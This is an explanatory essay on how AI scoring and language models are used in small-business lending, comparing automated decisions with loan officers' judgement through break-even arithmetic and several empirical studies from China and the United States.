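# AI and loan officers in small-business lending: support, replacement and responsibility

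## How a small-business loan is decided and where AI enters

Small-business lending means providing credit to firms such as shops, workshops, restaurants and small farms. Banks, credit unions and online lenders make these loans, as do microfinance institutions, which specialise in very small loans to people banks seldom serve. A loan officer finds or meets the borrower, gathers information, and either decides on the loan or recommends a decision to someone more senior. Underwriting is the judgement of whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long.

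Since the 1990s, statistical models have supplied part of that judgement by estimating how likely the borrower is to repay. Newer models use far more data, and language models (the technology behind chatbots) now read the borrower's documents and draft the write-up of the case. Lenders therefore have to settle how much of the work stays with the loan officer and whether the officer still makes the decision.

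### One application, from first contact to collection

Suppose the owner of a grocery shop wants to borrow 20,000 dollars for a refrigerated cabinet and extra stock. The loan involves seven tasks, from the first conversation to the last instalment, and lenders differ in who does each one. The *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the agency that insures American bank deposits, gives the most complete account for the United States. It uses answers that banks gave in 2022.

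The lender first has to find a client. An officer at a small-town bank or a microfinance lender may know the local businesses and visit them in person. A large bank is more likely to write to firms that already have an account with it, and an online lender advertises. The lender then gathers proof of identity, tax returns, bank statements and a list of existing debts. The FDIC (2024) reported that very few American banks let a borrower complete an application entirely online, so an employee usually still has to ask for these documents.

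The officer may then visit the shop to count the stock, see whether customers come in and ask why takings fell in March. Someone with a say in the decision meets the applicant at 89 percent of small banks, 39 percent of large banks and 24 percent of banks with more than 50 billion dollars in assets.

The officer, or a credit analyst at head office, then works out whether the shop's cash flow covers the new repayments and writes a credit memo, an internal document describing the borrower, the purpose of the loan, the figures, the risks and the proposed terms. For a $25,000 loan, the surveyed size closest to the grocer's, 89 percent of small banks and 85 percent of large ones let the first person in the approval chain sign, so at many small banks the person who signs may also have met the owner. For a $1 million loan, only one small bank in eight lets that first person sign. About half of large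 banks and 29 percent of small ones can approve a small, simple loan within one business day, and roughly three-quarters of all banks can within five.

After the loan is paid out, someone watches for late payments and falling balances, and someone collects if the instalments stop. Large banks tend to give these jobs to separate departments. In microfinance, the officer who recommended the loan usually does both in person, and so learns how earlier judgements turned out.

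### Why a small firm is hard to judge

A small grocer has a tax return and some bank statements, whereas a listed company publishes audited accounts that rating agencies and analysts study. Only 8 percent of the banks that the FDIC surveyed examine audited statements for most or all of their $25,000 loans, and 19 percent look at a credit score for the business. Far more look at the owner. For loans of that size, 87 percent check the owner's personal credit score, and 88 percent look at guarantees, typically the owner's promise to repay from personal assets if the firm cannot.

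Another reason, besides thin paperwork, is that the owner's money and the firm's money mix in a firm this small. The owner pays a supplier from the household account, takes groceries home from the shop, or covers a relative's rent out of the till. A weak month in the business account may reflect poor sales or school fees. An illness in the family can cause a default that nothing in the shop's trading suggested. An analyst who sees only the business account can overestimate or underestimate the firm's health.

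Economists divide what a lender might know about such a borrower into hard and soft information. Hard information, such as bank balances and repayment history, can be recorded as numbers and checked by someone who has never met the borrower. Soft information is knowledge that is difficult to record or verify, such as an impression of the owner's honesty or the likelihood that relatives would help in a bad month. In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2018) point out that putting a number on something does not make it hard. An officer can rate an owner's honesty at three out of five, but the rating is hard only if every colleague would mean the same thing by a three. Liberti and Petersen treat hard and soft as the two ends of a continuum, with most information falling between them.

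One employee can collect hard information and another, or a program, can act on it without losing anything. Soft information includes the circumstances of the conversation and who conducted it, and the officer often cannot tell in advance which detail will matter. According to Liberti and Petersen, this is why the person who collects soft information often also makes the decision.

Among American banks, 81 percent of small ones consider the loan officer's own assessment for most or all of their $25,000 loans, compared with 44 percent of large ones. When asked what matters most in an application of that size, 59 percent of large banks put credit-bureau information first. Only 11 percent of small banks did, and most of the other small banks named the firm's financial position. Very few banks of either size ranked qualitative factors first, so even at small banks the officer's impressions only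 supplement the figures. How much of those impressions a model could capture is disputed.

### Two errors and a break-even point

A lender can err by approving a loan that later defaults or by rejecting an applicant who would have repaid. Stricter standards reduce bad approvals but increase wrong rejections. The lender can see from its records which loans defaulted, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, because it has no repayment records for them.

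How much risk to accept depends on what each outcome is worth. Let *p* be the default probability, the estimated chance that the borrower will not repay as agreed. Let *m* be the margin the lender earns if the borrower repays, and *L* the loss if the borrower defaults, both as shares of the principal. The expected profit on each dollar lent is

(1 − *p*)*m* − *pL*

This is positive when *p*(*m* + *L*) is smaller than *m*. The break-even default probability is therefore

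*p*\* = *m* / (*m* + *L*)

With a margin of 10 percent and a loss of 60 percent, *p*\* is 0.10/0.70, or about 14.3 percent. On the grocer's loan, the lender would gain 2,000 dollars if the grocer repays and lose 12,000 if the grocer defaults, so one default cancels the profit on six good loans.

The cut-off depends on the loan's terms. Collateral that halves the loss to 30 percent raises *p*\* to 25 percent, and a margin of only 5 percent lowers it to about 7.7 percent. If handling an application costs *c*, as a share of principal, whether or not the borrower repays, the cut-off becomes (*m* − *c*)/(*m* + *L*). If the staff time costs, for illustration, 500 dollars, *c* is 2.5 percent of a 20,000-dollar loan, and the cut-off drops from 14.3 to 10.7 percent. On a 200,000-dollar loan, *c* is only 0.25 percent, and the cut-off is 13.9 percent. Saving an officer's time therefore raises the cut-off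 much more for a small loan than for a large one.

The formula has two limits. It counts only the lender's money, so it leaves out whatever the grocer loses by going without the cold cabinet. It also takes *p* as given, though nobody knows *p*. A model with access to the grocer's bank account might estimate *p* at 17 percent because deposits fell in the spring, which means refusal. An officer who knows that roadworks had closed the street might estimate it at 11 percent and lend. The officer could be right, but could also be fond of the owner or earn a bonus on every loan made, which is an agency problem, meaning a conflict between the officer's interests and the lender's.

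### From credit reports to language models

For a long time, lenders and borrowers knew each other. Liberti and Petersen describe an early change in the nineteenth-century United States, when better transport and communications let merchants sell to distant strangers. Credit agencies, including the Mercantile Agency, founded in 1841, collected opinions from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced them to two ratings, one roughly for the customer's net worth and one for the customer's ability and willingness to repay. Sellers could then use these ratings to grant credit without having met the customer or the informant. Liberti and Petersen call this the hardening of soft information and note that it loses some information or context.

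Loan officers continued to make most decisions on bank loans to small firms for another century, until credit scoring arrived in the 1990s. To build a score, an analyst takes many past loans, marks which ones defaulted, and finds the weights on the borrowers' recorded traits that best separate the defaulters from the rest. Applying those weights to a new applicant gives an estimate of *p*, which the lender compares with its cut-off. For small firms, much of the predictive power came from the owner's personal credit record, which the credit bureaus already held, so a bank could assess a small loan cheaply and from far away. Scoring had spread enough for Frame, Srinivasan and Woosley (2001) to study its effect on small-business lending. According to *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), it was still unclear in November 2025 whether logistic regression, the standard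 scoring technique, counts as AI under the European Union's AI Act.

Machine learning changed both the form of the model and the data that go into it. A decision tree sorts past borrowers by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the account went below zero more than three times last quarter and, if so, whether card takings rose in the same months. A model that combines many such trees can give the same fact a different weight depending on the facts around it, without an analyst specifying the combination beforehand. Lenders can train these models on transaction data, such as the individual deposits, supplier payments and card sales in an account, which are months more recent than a tax return. In 2025, supervisors held workshops with 13 European banks that used AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Singh and colleagues report that tree-based models were the main type used for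 credit scoring and that none of the banks let a model keep learning after deployment.

Language models are the most recent addition, and they handle text. A lender can use one to pull the rent and expiry date out of a lease, check a tax return against bank statements, or draft the credit memo. The language model usually produces prose for a banker to read, while a separate scoring model estimates *p*.

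### What banks use AI for in 2026

Most current uses of AI are in the work surrounding the lending decision, and fewer replace the decision itself. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 79 percent of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI for process automation and 54 percent for credit risk modelling. Many of those firms never lend to businesses, so the figures are only a rough guide to how common each use is among business lenders.

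The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI to score credit. Its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) reports that the models supported human decisions except on small retail loans, which some banks automated. No bank used generative AI, the kind that produces text, for scoring, and the banks cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness as reasons.

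Generative AI has entered the process at other points. In the speech *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, lists document analysis, customer support and relationship management among the areas where large banks increasingly use it. By October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) described tools that score business borrowers and draft the loan memo before the bankers meet, often at banks that had not updated their rules to cover them. EY's *Case study* (2026), a consultancy's account of its own business, describes a global bank that uses AI to review commercial loan documents.

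Accounting advisers cited in *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) say that banks now also use AI on existing loans to refresh a borrower's credit score, update the value of collateral and match terms across loan documents, while people still set the reserve against losses.

Fully automated approval was less common when the FDIC asked banks about it in 2022. Among large banks, 28 percent could automatically approve a $25,000 business loan, 11 percent a $250,000 loan and 1 percent a $1 million loan. Among small banks, 2 percent could do so for a $25,000 loan. Those answers are four years old, and regulators are still finding out what has happened since. In 2026, American bank examiners began asking banks to map where they use AI in lending and other higher-risk work, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

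### Who decides, and who does the rest

A lender can arrange the decision on the grocer's loan in four ways.

The officer may decide without a machine recommendation on whether to approve the loan or on what terms. Most small banks still check the owner's personal credit score, even for small loans, and that score comes from a statistical model. But the officer decides how to combine it with all the other information.

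In another arrangement, the officer decides with advice from a model. The model produces a default probability or a recommendation, and a person must act before any decision takes effect, which is what "human in the loop" should mean. If the officer departs from the recommendation on approval or terms, that is an override. In practice, banks use "human in the loop" more loosely. Of the nine banks that answered for credit scoring in the ECB's workshops, four said that AI supported the decision without making it, one said that staff manually reviewed the AI's decisions, one said that no human was in the loop, and three gave some other answer. At some banks, staff only explained the decision to customers who asked, which does not meet the definition above.

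Under routing, a rule sends some applications to automatic decision and others to an officer. The rule might approve everyone whose estimated *p* is below 5 percent, refuse everyone above 30 percent and pass the rest to an officer, or it might go by loan size. Cometa's *Fintech and traditional banks* contrasts, from a supervisor's perspective, human oversight that is part of a credit committee's work with oversight that often extends only to escalated cases. Routing describes how the lender handles its applications as a whole, so even at a bank with many officers, no officer judges a grocer's application if the rule sends it to automatic decision.

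Under full automation, the model's decision takes effect for every applicant without a person reviewing the individual case. People still choose the data, build the model and set the cut-off, but they do this for all applicants at once.

None of this determines who performs the other six tasks. A microfinance lender could automate every approval and still send officers out to find clients, visit shops and collect instalments. The officers' work would be much the same, except that they could no longer approve loans. A bank could instead leave approval to the officer and have software gather the documents, analyse the accounts and draft the memo. If the memo makes no recommendation, the officer formally decides alone. But an officer who has not visited the shop or read the statements knows the grocer only through the memo, and has no reason to ask about the roadworks if the memo leaves them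 out.

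## The case for letting the machine decide

A loan officer who knows a borrower only through a memo may add little to the decision except delay, and some lenders have removed the officer from the process. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) write that automation can save time and wages, make decisions more accurate and reduce conflicts of interest. Khoei, reviewing research on consumer credit, adds that it can extend loans to riskier borrowers without more defaults. The saving in wages is clear, but it is harder to establish whether machines also choose better loans. Two large comparisons of machine and human decisions address that question directly.

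### Three minutes, one second, no officer

The best-known example of full automation is MYbank, an online bank in Hangzhou that lends to very small firms. Its largest shareholder, with 30 percent, is Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay. MYbank calls its lending model "3-1-0", meaning three minutes to apply, one second to approve and no human intervention. A decision made in one second has to rest on records that the bank already holds or can fetch at once. In September 2026 the bank introduced an AI agent that offers credit, commercial-bill and tax services to 42 million small-business users. It also disclosed that it now used AI in risk control and approval, according to *网商银行推出首个小微普惠金融Agent* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 钛媒体.

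MYbank's financial statements show that revenue fell 3.5 percent in 2025 to 20.5 billion yuan (about 3 billion dollars), while net profit rose 4 percent to 3.3 billion yuan (An, 2026, *Gap in China's Private Bank Performance Widens as WeBank Dominates Profits*). Total assets were 504.6 billion yuan, an average of about 12,000 yuan (roughly 1,800 dollars) for each of its 42 million users. Some users owe nothing and others owe far more, but the typical sum is well below the grocer's 20,000 dollars.

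The argument from cost is strongest for loans of that size. With a margin of 10 percent, a lender that spends 500 dollars of staff time on each application loses money on any loan under 5,000 dollars, even if every borrower repays. If the decision costs one dollar, the minimum falls to 10 dollars. An officer can still serve someone who wants 1,800 dollars if the officer's time is cheap, as it is in much of microfinance, or if the interest rate is high. Otherwise the borrower gets no offer. In that case the machine only has to keep defaults below the break-even point, not judge better than an officer would. MYbank's profit suggests that its lending as a whole stays below that point, but it does not show how many of the loans went bad or whether officers would have picked better borrowers.

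How much time a lender saves by using a model depends on what else it has to do. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a Chinese small-business lender where an application typically took one to two weeks, but the loan officer worked on it for only a little over an hour. If that lender had replaced its officers with a model, borrowers would still have waited for someone to visit the business and collect its accounts. MYbank can therefore approve a loan in one second as much because it has the data in advance as because it has no loan officer.

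### The luck of the draw

The size of a borrower's loan can depend on which officer reviews the file. The lender in Liu's study assigned files to officers at random, so each officer had much the same mix of borrowers, but some officers consistently approved larger loans than others. A World Economic Forum (2014) article charts 282 loans made in June 2012 at the same interest rate and for the same term. One officer approved more money than another at every level of the lender's measure of credit quality.

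The same officer's decisions also vary from day to day. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that officers at a major Chinese bank were more likely to reject retail borrowers of low social and economic status without careful review when they were short of attention. *Making sense of soft information* (2018) found that officers' use of soft information at a credit union led to worse loans when they were busy, before weekends and around national holidays. It also led to worse loans when officer and borrower were both men, which looks more like favouritism than fatigue.

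This kind of bias shows up in profits. If examiners hold one group to a higher standard, borrowers from that group who barely qualify for a loan should be more profitable than other borrowers who barely qualify. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, found this pattern for immigrant and older applicants at a high-cost British lender. The pattern appeared in long-run profit but not in the short-run measure the lender used to judge its examiners, so examiners had no reason to correct the bias.

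Because a scoring model always returns the same answer for the same data, an applicant's result does not depend on when the application is assessed. This consistency does not correct a badly chosen target. If the British lender had trained a model on its short-run measure, the model would probably have undervalued the same applicants, and done so in every case.

### The same borrowers, with the loans reshuffled

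Evenness would not justify using the machine if it made worse loans. Liu tested this on the records of a lender that operated in 23 Chinese cities from 2011 to 2015 and made unsecured loans averaging about 55,000 yuan (8,000 dollars). Every borrower paid an effective rate of 24 to 25 percent a year, so once an officer had accepted an applicant, the main decision left was the size of the loan.

Liu's full 2020 draft covers 33,879 loans that 28 officers approved. Field employees visited each business, collected its bank statements and other accounts, and took photographs. An officer at headquarters then worked from the file and, in about half of cases, phoned the borrower or the borrower's relatives or colleagues. The lender had no scoring model at the time. Its system recorded 70 facts about each borrower, and Liu had all of them, so the machine could use the same hard information as the officers.

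Liu trained a tree-based model on about four-fifths of the loans to predict repayment and kept the rest for the test. To create the machine-made contracts, Liu ranked each month's borrowers by predicted risk and reassigned the loans that officers had made, giving the largest to the safest borrower, the next largest to the next safest, and so on. For example, officers might have lent 80,000 yuan to a restaurant, 50,000 to a grocer and 30,000 to a workshop. If the model ranked the grocer safest and the restaurant riskiest, the grocer would now get 80,000, the workshop 50,000 and the restaurant 30,000. No borrower could receive more than the amount requested, a limit that affected fewer than 3 percent of cases. Because the loan sizes were otherwise unchanged, the lender would have needed almost exactly the same amount of money each month.

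One difficulty remained, since nobody knows how the grocer would have repaid a loan of a different size. A larger loan might tempt an owner into risk, or might pay for the stock that keeps the shop alive. Liu assumed a straight-line relation,

change in repayment = *β* × change in loan size

and estimated *β* from the random assignment. Generous and strict officers had similar borrowers, so a difference in how those borrowers repaid could be put down to the size of their loans. The estimate is too high if the generous officers were also better at turning away bad applicants, and Liu treats it as an upper bound. Its exact value matters little for the reshuffle, because one borrower's increase is another's decrease and the effects largely cancel.

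The table gives the profit on the test loans, measured as total repayments minus the amount lent, divided by the amount lent.

| Who or what sets the loan sizes | Profit rate |
|---|---|
| Officers, with the estimated effect of soft information removed | 14.0% |
| Officers, as they actually decided | 15.6% |
| Linear model | 13.5% |
| Tree-based model | 21.5% |

The tree-based model raised profit by 5.9 percentage points, or 38 percent. The returns on borrowers at the two ends of each ranking are more persuasive, because they use only actual repayments. The lender lost 16 percent on the tenth of borrowers whom the model rated worst and made 28 percent on the tenth it rated best. Liu inferred the officers' ranking from how much they lent relative to what each borrower had asked for. Their least favoured tenth returned 15 percent and their most favoured 17 percent, so they could barely tell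 the best borrowers from the worst. They were not guessing, though. Riskier borrowers tend to want larger loans, so lending random amounts would have produced a backwards ranking.

Liu checked whether the machine did better simply because it had more cases to learn from. When Liu retrained it each month on past loans only, it outperformed the officers from the sixth month on. It still did better when Liu trained a separate model on each officer's own past loans.

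### Why the officers lost

One reason is that people can attend to only so much. When Liu broke the 70 facts into 205 variables, 147 of them helped explain the model's predictions. Individual officers used between 25 and 56.

The officers also combined those variables simply, by adding up pluses and minuses. A linear formula accounts for 83 to 92 percent of the variation in an officer's decisions but only 66 percent of the variation in the model's predictions. The rest of the variation in the model's predictions depends on combinations of variables, such as a level of schooling that matters in one trade but not in another. The linear model in the table used the same data and earned less than the officers did, so using a model did not by itself raise earnings.

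Officers also overreacted to alarming accounting figures, lending too little to borrowers who had them. Liu called a borrower's file salient if at least one figure fell in the worst 5 percent for all borrowers. Such figures are a real warning, since 28.1 percent of defaulters had one, against 15.8 percent of those who repaid. Experience did not reduce the overreaction, which was if anything larger among officers who had handled more applications.

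But the alarming figures also prompted officers to gather more information. To isolate soft information, Liu built a model that imitated how each officer used the recorded data. Liu then attributed any difference between the model's decision and the officer's to calls and photographs. That difference also includes the effects of mood and mistakes, but it predicted repayment, so some of it reflected knowledge. It predicted repayment better for borrowers with a salient figure, and officers spent 77 minutes on those borrowers' files instead of 68. Similarly, a fall in the grocer's spring deposits makes the officer too pessimistic but also leads the officer to call and learn about the roadworks.

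Liu estimates that the soft information was worth at least 1.6 points of profit (14.0 versus 15.6 percent), while better handling of the recorded facts was worth 7.5 points (14.0 versus 21.5 percent). A lender that fully automates the decision gives up the first gain to get the second, which would have increased profit at this lender.

The trade-off is an estimate, because the lender never ran the model. Every borrower in the data had already passed an officer, so Liu's comparison covers how much to lend, not whether the model could have replaced the officers in choosing whom to reject. Some borrowers might also have turned down a smaller offer. The model also depended on field employees, who visited the businesses and supplied the accounts it used.

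### A coin toss between underwriter and machine

A large American car lender introduced an automated system in 2013, kept its human underwriters, and ran an experiment in which each application had an even chance of going to the machine or to a person. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) analysed the results in the published version of *Rise of the Machines*. The experiment covered about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships, of which about 140,000 became loans.

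Human underwriters made a 26.4 percent profit on their loans, and the machine made 2.7 percentage points more (a 10.2 percent improvement). The machine's loans had a default rate 1.6 percentage points (6.8 percent) lower, even though their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher. Riskier borrowers normally pay higher rates, so this combination means the machine matched price to risk more closely.

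According to Jansen and colleagues, the machine put each borrower's details into a regression equation, much as an ordinary credit score does. Human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. In Liu's data a linear model did worse than the officers, but at the car lender an equation of roughly that kind did better than people using coarse tiers. How sophisticated a model has to be evidently depends on the human process it replaces.

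Jansen and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. The first is an agency problem. A dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders and takes the bid that suits the dealer best, and underwriters earned commission on the business they won. If a high-risk buyer wanted to borrow more than 125 percent of the car's value, the lender required an exception and a higher rate. Just below that line, an underwriter could offer a risky buyer a low-rate loan and win the auction without breaking a rule. Human-approved loans clustered just under the line, and the borrowers were more likely to have been bankrupt before. Jansen and colleagues found that after 36 months, machine-approved loans in this range had a default rate 8 points lower, and the machine's profit advantage widened to 7.5 points.

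The other cause is complexity, which Jansen and colleagues measured as the expected error in forecasting whether a loan will default. People and the machine performed alike on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and harder to predict, people's results got worse while the machine's stayed fairly steady. Many lenders assume that people do better on difficult loans, and assign those loans to them. But a person has an advantage only when there is something useful to learn from a telephone call, which is not true of every loan that is hard to predict from recorded data.

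Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, asks about the same two mechanisms, better incentives and better information processing. A lender can fix poor incentives more cheaply than poor information processing, for example by paying underwriters for loans that are still sound after two years, or by letting the interest rate rise gradually instead of jumping at 125 percent. The profit lost at that cut-off is therefore a weaker argument for full automation than the profit lost on complex loans.

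The study randomized applications, but the researchers could observe repayment only on the loans that were made, so the data would not show whether the machine rejected buyers who would have repaid. The profit figure is also partly a forecast, because about two-fifths of the loans were still running when the data ended. But among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the machine's advantage was 2.5 points, so the forecast did not create the advantage.

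### From cars to shops

Some of this applies directly to business lending. Combining a volume bonus with a sharp cut-off encourages the same behaviour whether the rule concerns a car's value or a shop's cash flow. Liu's results suggest that weighing dozens of recorded facts about a borrower is difficult in small-business lending too.

The size of the gain is less likely to carry over to small-business lending. The car lender charged people with poor credit about 19 percent on average, and roughly a quarter of the loans its staff approved defaulted, so it had a great deal to gain from ranking applicants better. A bank whose business borrowers seldom default has less to gain, especially since people and the machine performed alike on the safest car loans. A car lender can also repossess the car and easily look up its resale price. The grocer's extra stock will be gone by the time the loan fails,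 so the lending decision depends more on judging the grocer.

The two studies also don't compare machines with people who have visited the borrower's business. The car underwriters dealt with dealers, and Liu's officers worked from files and telephones at headquarters. At a small American bank, someone with a say in the decision has usually made such a visit. The results are therefore good evidence for automating decisions that a distant employee now makes from a file, but much weaker evidence for overruling an officer who knows the area.

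### Models trained in good years

Liu's loan records end in 2015, and the car-loan records run from 2013 to July 2019, a period with no American recession. A model learns how the recorded facts correlated with default during the period its data cover, and a downturn can change that correlation for all borrowers at once.

The break-even default probability worked out earlier for the grocer was 14.3 percent. On the same terms, a borrower whom the model gives a 12 percent probability of default earns the lender an expected 1.6 cents per dollar lent. If a recession raises every borrower's true probability of default by half, this borrower's becomes 18 percent, and the lender can expect to lose 2.6 cents per dollar. The model keeps approving such loans until someone retrains it or changes the cut-off. Officers misjudge recessions too, but 40 officers are unlikely to all make the same mistake at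 once. A lender can, though, tighten the model's cut-off for every applicant within a day, faster than it could persuade 40 officers to be stricter. The lender must first notice the problem, which takes time because defaults come months after the loans are made.

Chinese lenders may soon provide some evidence. The economist Dong Ximiao argues in *金融服务小微* (2026), a column for the business news outlet Caixin (财新网), that banks competing for the best small firms have pushed interest rates too low to cover the risk, and that bad loans are building up faster as a result. Thinner margins also lower the default rate at which lending breaks even, so a cut-off that was right at last year's interest rates approves too many borrowers at this year's.

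Official figures would be slow to show the damage. The Xinhua report *三季度末普惠型小微企业贷款余额同比增长6.4%* (张, 2026) puts the bad-loan ratio of China's commercial banks at 1.54 percent at the end of September 2026. That ratio covers loans of every kind, and rapid growth lowers it because new loans enter the total before they have had time to fail. A bank with 4 bad loans in 100 can halve its ratio by making 100 new ones. Small-business lending in China is no longer growing rapidly. The balance was 38.79 trillion yuan in March 2026 and 38.8 trillion in September.

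## The case for letting the officer decide with AI's help

With full automation, the lender that Liu studied would have handled the recorded facts better but lost its officers' soft information. A lender that shows officers the model's recommendation and leaves the decision to them could in principle have both advantages. The officer starts from the model's assessment of the records, adds what the records leave out, and changes the recommendation where that information matters.

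The view that loan officers add value predates today's models. The economist James Wang, whose World Economic Forum article charted how much more one officer lent than another, argued that officers were valuable despite their biases, even alongside an automated model with plenty of hard information and repayment data.

### What an override has to achieve

A lender gains from letting an officer decide with a model's help as long as the officer's overrides make money on balance. The officer doesn't have to judge borrowers better than the model does overall, because the officer changes the outcome only when the two disagree.

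If the model puts the default probability of 100 applicants like the grocer at 17 percent, it recommends refusing them all, because the lender breaks even at 14.3 percent. An officer who learns about the roadworks, and about similar facts in other cases, might pick out applicants whose true risk is 11 percent. The lender earns an expected 2.3 cents on each dollar lent to them. If the officer instead approves applicants because they seem pleasant, their average risk is still 17 percent, and the lender loses an expected 1.9 cents per dollar. If an officer makes both kinds of override, about 45 percent of them must rest on real knowledge for the lender to break even.

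So the officer has to know something the model lacks, and has to leave the model's recommendation alone when the only reasons to change it are a bonus, a friendship or a bad mood.

### A slider for half the lenders

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested the value of extra discretion in an experiment on trade credit, where a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that collects their payment records every month and adds data from credit bureaus, company filings and other sources. A neural network (a model that learns patterns from past examples) estimates how likely each customer is to pay on time. The platform turns the estimate into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. This kind of trade credit carries no interest, so the supplier mainly chooses how much to allow.

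The experiment covered 428 suppliers and nearly 500,000 customers. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider on each customer's page. The slider started at the recommended credit line, and the supplier could drag it up or down to reflect private information about the customer. The other half saw the recommendation as a fixed number.

Suppliers who had the slider deviated further from the recommendations. The gap between the recommended line and the amount lent had averaged about 51 percent, and it widened by 18 percentage points more for them than for suppliers without it. Their total lending did not change, but they shifted credit from the safest customers towards some whom the model scored lower, making many small cuts and fewer large increases.

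Over the next two months, late payments fell 13 percent more at the suppliers with the slider, and their customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose 2 to 3 points more. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. For public companies and private ones that used social media, suppliers did equally well with and without the slider. Costello and colleagues infer that models can now gather much of the information that once required a relationship, so humans have an advantage only with the most obscure borrowers.

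Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion led to worse repayment in the slider group than in the control group. The slider group's total sales orders also grew by 68 percent relative to the control group, so these suppliers may have knowingly accepted risk to win business. Unlike a bank, a supplier can recover a credit loss through its margin on the goods.

In *Technology is changing lending*, Sutherland (2020) doubts that the suppliers were drawing on relationships. The control group could also depart from the recommendations, and both groups had done so freely before the experiment, so the slider may have worked as a reminder. Sutherland also notes that the extra departures were nearly three times as large for new customers as for old ones, whom a supplier should know better. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers most closely, while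 the model has seen few payments from them. Even if the slider was only a reminder, the suppliers moved credit towards customers who then paid better, so their adjustments contained information, whether or not it came from relationships.

The experiment compared more human discretion with less, and neither group let the machine decide. It also followed payments for only two months, which is too short to test judgements about a two-year loan.

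### Why one lender brought officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender in Zhejiang, a province on China's east coast, that has tried officers alone, AI alone and the two together. The licensed company was founded in December 2015, and its clients are small-business owners seeking several hundred thousand yuan. From 2016 to 2020 its officers decided on every loan. In 2021 it handed all decisions to an AI system. In mid-2023 it hired a new group of officers, kept the AI, and gave the officers the final say.

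The main reason was a cap on interest rates. The AI had offset high risk with high rates, and once regulators limited those rates, it refused far more applicants. If a default costs 60 percent of the principal, cutting the margin from 15 to 10 percent lowers the break-even default probability from 20 to 14.3 percent. Every applicant whose default probability falls between those two figures would then be refused instead of accepted. The refusals held back the company's growth while it also faced competition. In a presentation of the study, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add that the company wanted to reach more clients for whom soft information might matter.

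The officers' return is therefore weak evidence that the AI had been choosing badly. Many of its rejections may have been correct under the cap. The company needed someone to find the wrong ones, but it also had the separate aim of lending more.

### Half an hour with the applicant

An owner applies through the company's app, its website or a branch. A customer officer, whose job is to bring in applications, helps with the forms and collects the firm's accounts. The AI combines these with more than 20,000 variables, including the central bank's credit registry, purchased data and records of personal spending. It then writes a due-diligence report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term.

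The company assigns each application to a loan officer at random, so officers cannot pick friends or easy cases. The officer reads the report, meets online with the applicant and the customer officer for about 30 minutes, and then decides whether to approve a credit line and on what terms. Clients draw on the line when they need money, four times on average. Nobody has to visit the shop, so the officer has less chance to gather soft information than one at a small-town bank.

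Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 credit lines that 24 officers approved in 2024. They left out another 6,791 because their repayment periods had not ended.

| | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit per loan | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

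The officers lent more, for longer and at lower rates. The AI had recommended refusing 60.9 percent of these borrowers. The officers' terms earned an estimated 1,044 yuan (about 150 dollars) more per loan than the AI's would have. The profit figures leave out wages, so that sum has to cover the officer's time, including time spent on applicants the officer turned down.

The officers' average contribution per loan was 0.209 percent of the amount borrowed. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.164 percentage points, about thirty times the average. In roughly 43 percent of loans, the officer did worse than the AI's terms would have.

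### How much of the gain is just larger loans

The lender never lent on the AI's terms in 2024, so Chen and colleagues had to estimate the profit those terms would have earned. They scaled each client's drawings and repayments by the ratio of the AI's credit limit to the officer's and used a different interest rate, but left the client's record of payment and default unchanged.

Under those assumptions, a larger limit almost guarantees a gain on any client who repays. Suppose the officer sets a limit *k* times the AI's at the same interest rate, and the lender earns *r* on each yuan borrowed. The officer's contribution, as a share of the amount borrowed, is

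*r*(1 − 1/*k*)

If the officer doubles the limit and the loan earns 8 percent, the officer's contribution is 4 percent. If the client defaults and the lender loses 40 percent, the contribution is minus 20 percent. An officer who doubled every limit would produce many modest gains and a few heavy losses, and the actual results follow the same pattern. The difference in loan size accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in the officers' contribution.

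An example from Chen and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the scaling. The AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8 percent, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8 percent. The client borrowed 100,000 and repaid it within the year, giving the lender a profit of 5,933 yuan. The method assumes that a client offered half the limit would have borrowed half as much, so it estimates the AI's profit at 3,491 yuan and counts the difference as the officer's gain. But the AI's limit would have covered the whole 100,000. If the client had borrowed that sum at the AI's rate, the profit would have been 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would count as a loss.

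The averages show the same pattern. The officers earned 8.1 yuan for every 100 yuan of credit limit, and the AI's terms would have earned 9.5. If the officers' larger limits had earned the AI's rate of profit, the average loan would have made about 3,300 yuan more than under the AI's terms. The officers' lower return on each yuan reduces that by about 2,300 yuan, which leaves the reported gain of 1,044 yuan, all of it from lending more.

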